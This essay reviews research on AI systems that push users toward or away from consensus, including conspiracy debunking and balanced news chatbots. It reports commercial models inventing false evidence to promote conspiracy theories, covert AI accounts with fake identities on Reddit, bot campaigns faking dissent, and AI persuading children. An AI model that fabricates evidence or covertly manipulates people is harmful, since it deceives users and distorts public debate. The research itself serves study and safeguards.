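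A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term, presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option, while leaving the others open. A boost, a term from Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff, gives people a skill they can use for their own purposes. A banner that says "Are you sure?" beside every majority opinion is a nudge, while showing a bookkeeper how to tell whether a loan compounds is a boost. The banner encourages people to doubt the majority whether or not it is right, and it stops working when it is removed. The bookkeeper can use the skill on the next contract, and it may show that the majority was right. However, there is little evidence so far that AI tools build lasting skills of this kind, so a tool designed as a boost may turn out to be a nudge.

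On one common view, an AI can steer people without violating their autonomy if it does so openly and gives them reasons they can examine and reject. An AI that announces it will argue against the colleagues' figure, and then points to the clause on compounding, meets both conditions. An AI that calls agreement cowardly gives no such reason, even if it is open about its aim. On this view, relying on the AI for the reason is no worse than relying on a colleague who noticed the same clause.

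Defenders of dissenting AI can add that an assistant can't avoid influencing people, since presenting the accepted answer first or leaving out the objections also affects what users believe. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the usual design is neutral, but it does not justify every kind of pressure. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose panels of AI agents that withhold a ready-made consensus and make users decide between conflicting arguments, in order to "forcibly" awaken analytical thinking. A user who has good reason to want a quick answer might object, even though the aim is to protect their independence.

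### When the consensus is right nine times out of ten

An AI that encourages everyone to reject a reliable consensus makes them less accurate. If the consensus is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a user who rejects a fifth of its answers, right and wrong alike, loses 18 correct answers and gains 2, so their score falls from 90 to 74.

Selective encouragement is better, but the AI has to be very good at selecting. Suppose it warns the user about 8 of the 10 questions that the consensus gets wrong and 9 of the 90 that it gets right. A user who rejects the consensus after every warning scores 89, while one who ignores the warnings scores 90. The consensus is wrong so rarely that most of the 17 warnings are false alarms. Rejecting the consensus after a warning raises the score only if a warning is more than nine times as likely when the consensus is wrong as when it is right, and here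 it is only eight times as likely.

The same warnings become useful if the AI asks the user to check the consensus answer instead of rejecting it. On the 83 questions without a warning, the user follows the consensus and gets 81 right. On the other 17, following the consensus would give 9 correct answers. If the user looks at the evidence and gets 13 of them right, the total rises from 90 to 94. The AI doesn't have to know the right answer to do this, but it still needs some idea of where the consensus is weak. For example, it could look for signs that everyone in the apparent majority relied on one source, or that the user has seen a document the others have not.

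One objection to this calculation is that it treats the reliability of the consensus as fixed. A consensus may be right so often partly because some people have questioned it, and if everyone deferred, nobody would correct its errors. A dissenter can therefore help the group even when their own answer is wrong. But people can voice a doubt without acting on it. The bookkeeper can tell the meeting about the 205 euros and still use the group's figure until somebody checks the contract. An AI could encourage people to report what they privately think while leaving them free to follow the consensus.

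### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

People who believe conspiracy theories often reject official accounts, sometimes because they are official, which is a form of anticonformity. An AI that praised dissent in general could strengthen such beliefs, but one that argued for the accepted account might seem to be enforcing conformity.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which they knew was an AI. The researchers instructed it to persuade them that the theory was false by answering their evidence. A control group talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average and reduced belief by 16.8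 points more than the control conversations in one experiment and 12.3 in the other. The effect had not changed significantly when the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months.

These figures come from the original paper, which *Science* flagged with an expression of concern in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the analysis applied the screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code added extra rows to the published dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, which cover 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original abstract, and still show a reduction of about 20 per cent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist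 Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The errors therefore don't seem to explain the effect.

Later experiments asked why the conversations work. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original approach | 10.9 |
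| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI informed without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI gave answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI tried to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the original. These conversations therefore come close to meeting both conditions for respecting autonomy, because most of the effect depended on reasons and much of it remained when people were told the AI's purpose. Announcing the purpose may still have weakened the effect a little, since the comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points.

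Trust in AI played a smaller part. People who trusted it more changed their minds more, but the conversations still reduced belief by an estimated 10.7 points among people whose trust was well below average. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 people, found that the method also works when people think the AI is human. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extended the method to new theories about the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk.

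The conversations did not turn most believers into sceptics. In the original version of the 2026 test, 16.5 per cent of people who began above the middle of the scale ended below it. Even so, the method compares well with older ones. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which debunking modestly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, particularly when it checked specific facts and offered another explanation.

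### Conformity, or a change of mind for good reasons

A person can exercise independent judgement and still end up agreeing with most experts. For example, someone who gives up a conspiracy theory because an AI has explained away their evidence is not conforming just because they now share the majority view.

An AI that moves people towards public opinion can also make them dissenters among their friends and family. Some participants in the 2026 experiments said that most or all of the people close to them agreed with the theory. Among the quarter with the most such support, the conversation still reduced belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group.

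People may follow the AI just as readily when it is wrong, which is a stronger reason to doubt that they were judging independently. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, 1,092 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 12.1 points when the AI argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it, although a fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories in these experiments false.

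On average, participants followed the AI about as far in either direction. They seem to have responded to what looked like evidence, which they couldn't easily check during the conversation. This is informational influence, and it leads to good judgement only if the source is accurate. However, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points towards the AI's position when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. Good evidence may therefore be more likely to change someone's mind completely, even if the average effect is the same.

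The AI in the debunking experiments was also assigned to argue against whichever theory the participant named, even though some conspiracies are real. A better version would first assess the evidence and tell the user when part of the theory was true. People could then treat its disagreement as evidence against the theory.

### Giving both sides equal space

A less forceful approach is to show people opposing views and let them choose what to read. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that offered eight news articles about climate change. Four gave the mainstream view and four gave an alternative view. Two of the alternative articles described a secret plot. Participants read summaries of at least four articles and then rated the chatbot.

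In the first study by Dubey and colleagues, the 84 people with strong conspiracy beliefs rated their trust in the AI at 5.48 out of 7, compared with 4.39 for the 93 people with weak conspiracy beliefs. The strong believers were also keener to use it again. The researchers had expected them to distrust it. A second study, with 23 people who believed conspiracy theories about climate change and 35 who did not, gave similar results. The researchers suggest that believers may have welcomed a source that gave space to views they consider neglected elsewhere.

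Neither study measured whether anyone's beliefs changed or became more accurate. In the first, people with strong conspiracy beliefs spent less time on three of the four mainstream articles, averaging 13 seconds on one of them compared with 30 for the other group. They also spent less time on one alternative article, so this is only weak evidence that they avoided opposing views. Giving both sides equal space, with four articles each, may also make a question seem more open than it is. A balanced chatbot could reach people who would refuse to talk to a debunker, but it would have to show them how strong the evidence is on each side.

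### Hidden accounts and persuasive models

People can choose whether to debate an AI only if they know it is an AI. In 2025, it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run AI accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some accounts claimed invented backgrounds, such as work as a trauma counsellor. Lee and Lee recount that the experiment caused an ethical controversy and that its organisers withdrew it after a public backlash.

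In the researchers' defence, people on this forum had asked for disagreement, but they had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and they thought they were hearing from other people. The invented backgrounds made this worse. A counsellor's experience is evidence about trauma, so a reader who gives weight to an invented counsellor is relying on false evidence, however good the rest of the argument is.

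Hidden accounts can fake either agreement or dissent. Fake dissent may take less effort, because a campaign against a correct consensus only has to make a settled question look open. A few accounts may be enough, just as a single dissenter greatly weakened the majority's influence in Asch's experiments. Lee and Lee warn that a small number of finely tuned bots could distort public debate in this way. They also describe a subtler tactic, in which agents change sides one after another to make a new consensus seem inevitable. Some of their participants took such changes as a sign that new reasons had accumulated, although the researchers had fixed the sequence in advance.

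Language models are persuasive enough for this risk to matter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which 19 models discussed 707 political issues. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by about 12 percentage points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A month after talking to an earlier version of GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models released in late 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, which older models had only matched.

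In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving AI models personal information about users increased their persuasive effect by less than half a percentage point on average, although many people fear this kind of persuasion. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Training a small model with downloadable weights to choose persuasive replies raised its effect from about 6 to about 9 points, level with a much larger commercial model, so a campaign doesn't need a leading company's best system.

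Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If a developer rewarded an AI for each user it persuaded to dissent, the AI might therefore make many less reliable claims.

Some models will invent evidence if asked. In their last experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues allowed four commercial models to do this. The table shows the results when they told the models to argue for a theory.

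| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Each of the four companies had chosen its own safeguards, so the difference suggests that developers can prevent much of this misuse but don't always do so. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

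Users can't be relied on to notice that an AI is steering them. In the first experiment, people rated the AI that promoted a conspiracy theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were better. Trust in AI also rose more among those who talked to the AI promoting the theory. This resembles the effect of flattery, because participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, and the AI told them their suspicions had merit.

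People were more careful about what they would say in public. The share of participants willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, after an AI argued for it. The posts were hypothetical, but this suggests that false beliefs may spread less easily than they form. The effects of a hidden campaign could also be larger than they look online, since some people may come to believe a theory without posting about it.

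### Children and people who already distrust others

Adults may be able to reject an AI's advice to dissent, but children might not. Williams, Breazeal and colleagues studied this in *My Doll Says It's OK* (2018) with 40 children aged four to ten. The children first judged whether it was OK to do five things, such as hitting another child or wearing a costume to daycare. Some then played noughts and crosses with My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that a researcher secretly controlled by phone. Others played with an adult, and a third group had no partner. The children with a partner heard it say that each of the five things was fine, and then judged them again.

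Children with the doll changed their answers significantly more often than children with no partner on the two moral questions, about hitting and teasing, but not on the three about social conventions. Children with the adult did so on the social convention questions but not on the moral ones. The researchers suggest that some children may have been testing how the doll would react, so a changed answer does not show that a child now thought hitting was acceptable.

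In the second part, 31 of the children received a box with a treat inside and instructions not to open it for five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged them to look. Children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, about as long as children alone, while those with the adult waited 3 minutes 51 seconds. Six of the eight children who opened the box were with the adult. Several children told the doll off, and one moved the box out of its reach.

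This result is reassuring about dolls, but only eight children heard the doll's encouragement, and they had known it for only a few minutes. The doll also sounded like a toddler, so some children treated it as a younger child who did not know the rules. Williams and colleagues expect a toy that sounds like an adult, or that a child has known for longer, to have more influence. Today's chatbots can meet both conditions, and they can answer a child's objections instead of repeating a script.

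An AI that encourages doubt may also put some adults at risk, such as the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study who saw ordinary events as signs of a conspiracy against them. If an AI praised such a person for questioning everyone, they might come to distrust the relatives or doctors who could help, and become more isolated. The AI might protect them by challenging their suspicions instead. The debunking experiments offer some hope that this could work, since they reduced even strongly held beliefs, but their participants were ordinary survey takers, and a delusion may not respond to evidence in the same way.

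Constant challenge could also be hard on people who struggle to follow an argument. Xu and colleagues argue that older people with declining mental abilities are especially vulnerable when an AI makes everything easy, but the same people may have the most trouble with a panel of disagreeing agents. The researchers acknowledge that success is also hard to measure, because a user whose eyes move back and forth between two arguments may be comparing them carefully or may be confused. They propose combining eye tracking with measurements of the pupils and brain activity, but have not tested this on users.

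Designers can't easily identify vulnerable users by their background. Across the four experiments on promoting and debunking conspiracy theories, age and political views did not reliably predict how much the AI changed people's beliefs. The AI had a larger effect in both directions on people who trusted AI more, and a smaller effect on people who used AI often.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

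Disclosure is the simplest safeguard, and an honest designer has little reason to avoid it, because the AI in the *Just the Facts* experiments was still persuasive when participants knew its purpose. For the same reason, disclosure may not protect people from a misleading AI. Warnings did not stop biased writing assistants from shifting people's opinions either, and most of the Heidelberg students did not describe the bots in their group as bots, even though the instructions had identified them. Disclosure lets people decide whether to take part, which the users of ChangeMyView could not do, but what the AI tells them still needs to be accurate.

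Letting users decide when an AI challenges them would partly answer the objection about steering. People could ask for opposition before an important decision and turn it off when they wanted a recipe. But they may avoid challenges to the beliefs that most need them. When design students could exempt ideas from an AI's criticism, most did. None of the experiments described here tested whether people judge better when they control the amount of challenge, so the case for user control rests mainly on respect for users' choices.

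There is better evidence for making the AI tell the truth. In one experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it promoted conspiracy theories, the share of false claims fell from 23 to 6 per cent, and the average rise in belief fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points. The AI remained about as good at debunking. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the AI was supposed to promote a theory but argued against it once it began listing accurate facts.

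The instruction did not fully solve the problem, because true statements can mislead. An AI promoting a theory about a secret programme can mention that the government once lied about a different one and leave out the evidence that this one never existed. Among conversations that promoted a theory, even the most accurate quarter raised belief, by about 5 points with the instruction and about 11 without it. Checking claims one at a time would miss misleading omissions, so the AI also has to judge whether its evidence supports the conclusion. Anyone who can write the AI's instructions can also leave this one out, so safeguards that developers build into the model matter more.

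Corrections can undo some of the damage. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and another AI rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and reached every participant, whereas the victims of a hidden campaign may never learn that they were misled.

Outside oversight might help. *LLM Wardens* (2026) considers using a separate model to watch over conversations in which an AI may be trying to manipulate someone. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' animated dog did something similar, and its warnings made people less likely to follow manipulative recommendations. For groups of bots, Lee and Lee call for transparency reports, external audits and ways to verify that agents are independent. These proposals are sensible but untested, and a platform would first have to find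 accounts whose owners want to hide them.

Developers need to measure accuracy as well as disagreement. If Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had recorded only how much the AI changed people's beliefs, the version that spread false theories would have looked about as successful as the one that corrected them. In the example with 100 questions, the AI's warnings led users to abandon 8 wrong answers but also 9 right ones, so counting only the wrong answers would make the warnings look successful.
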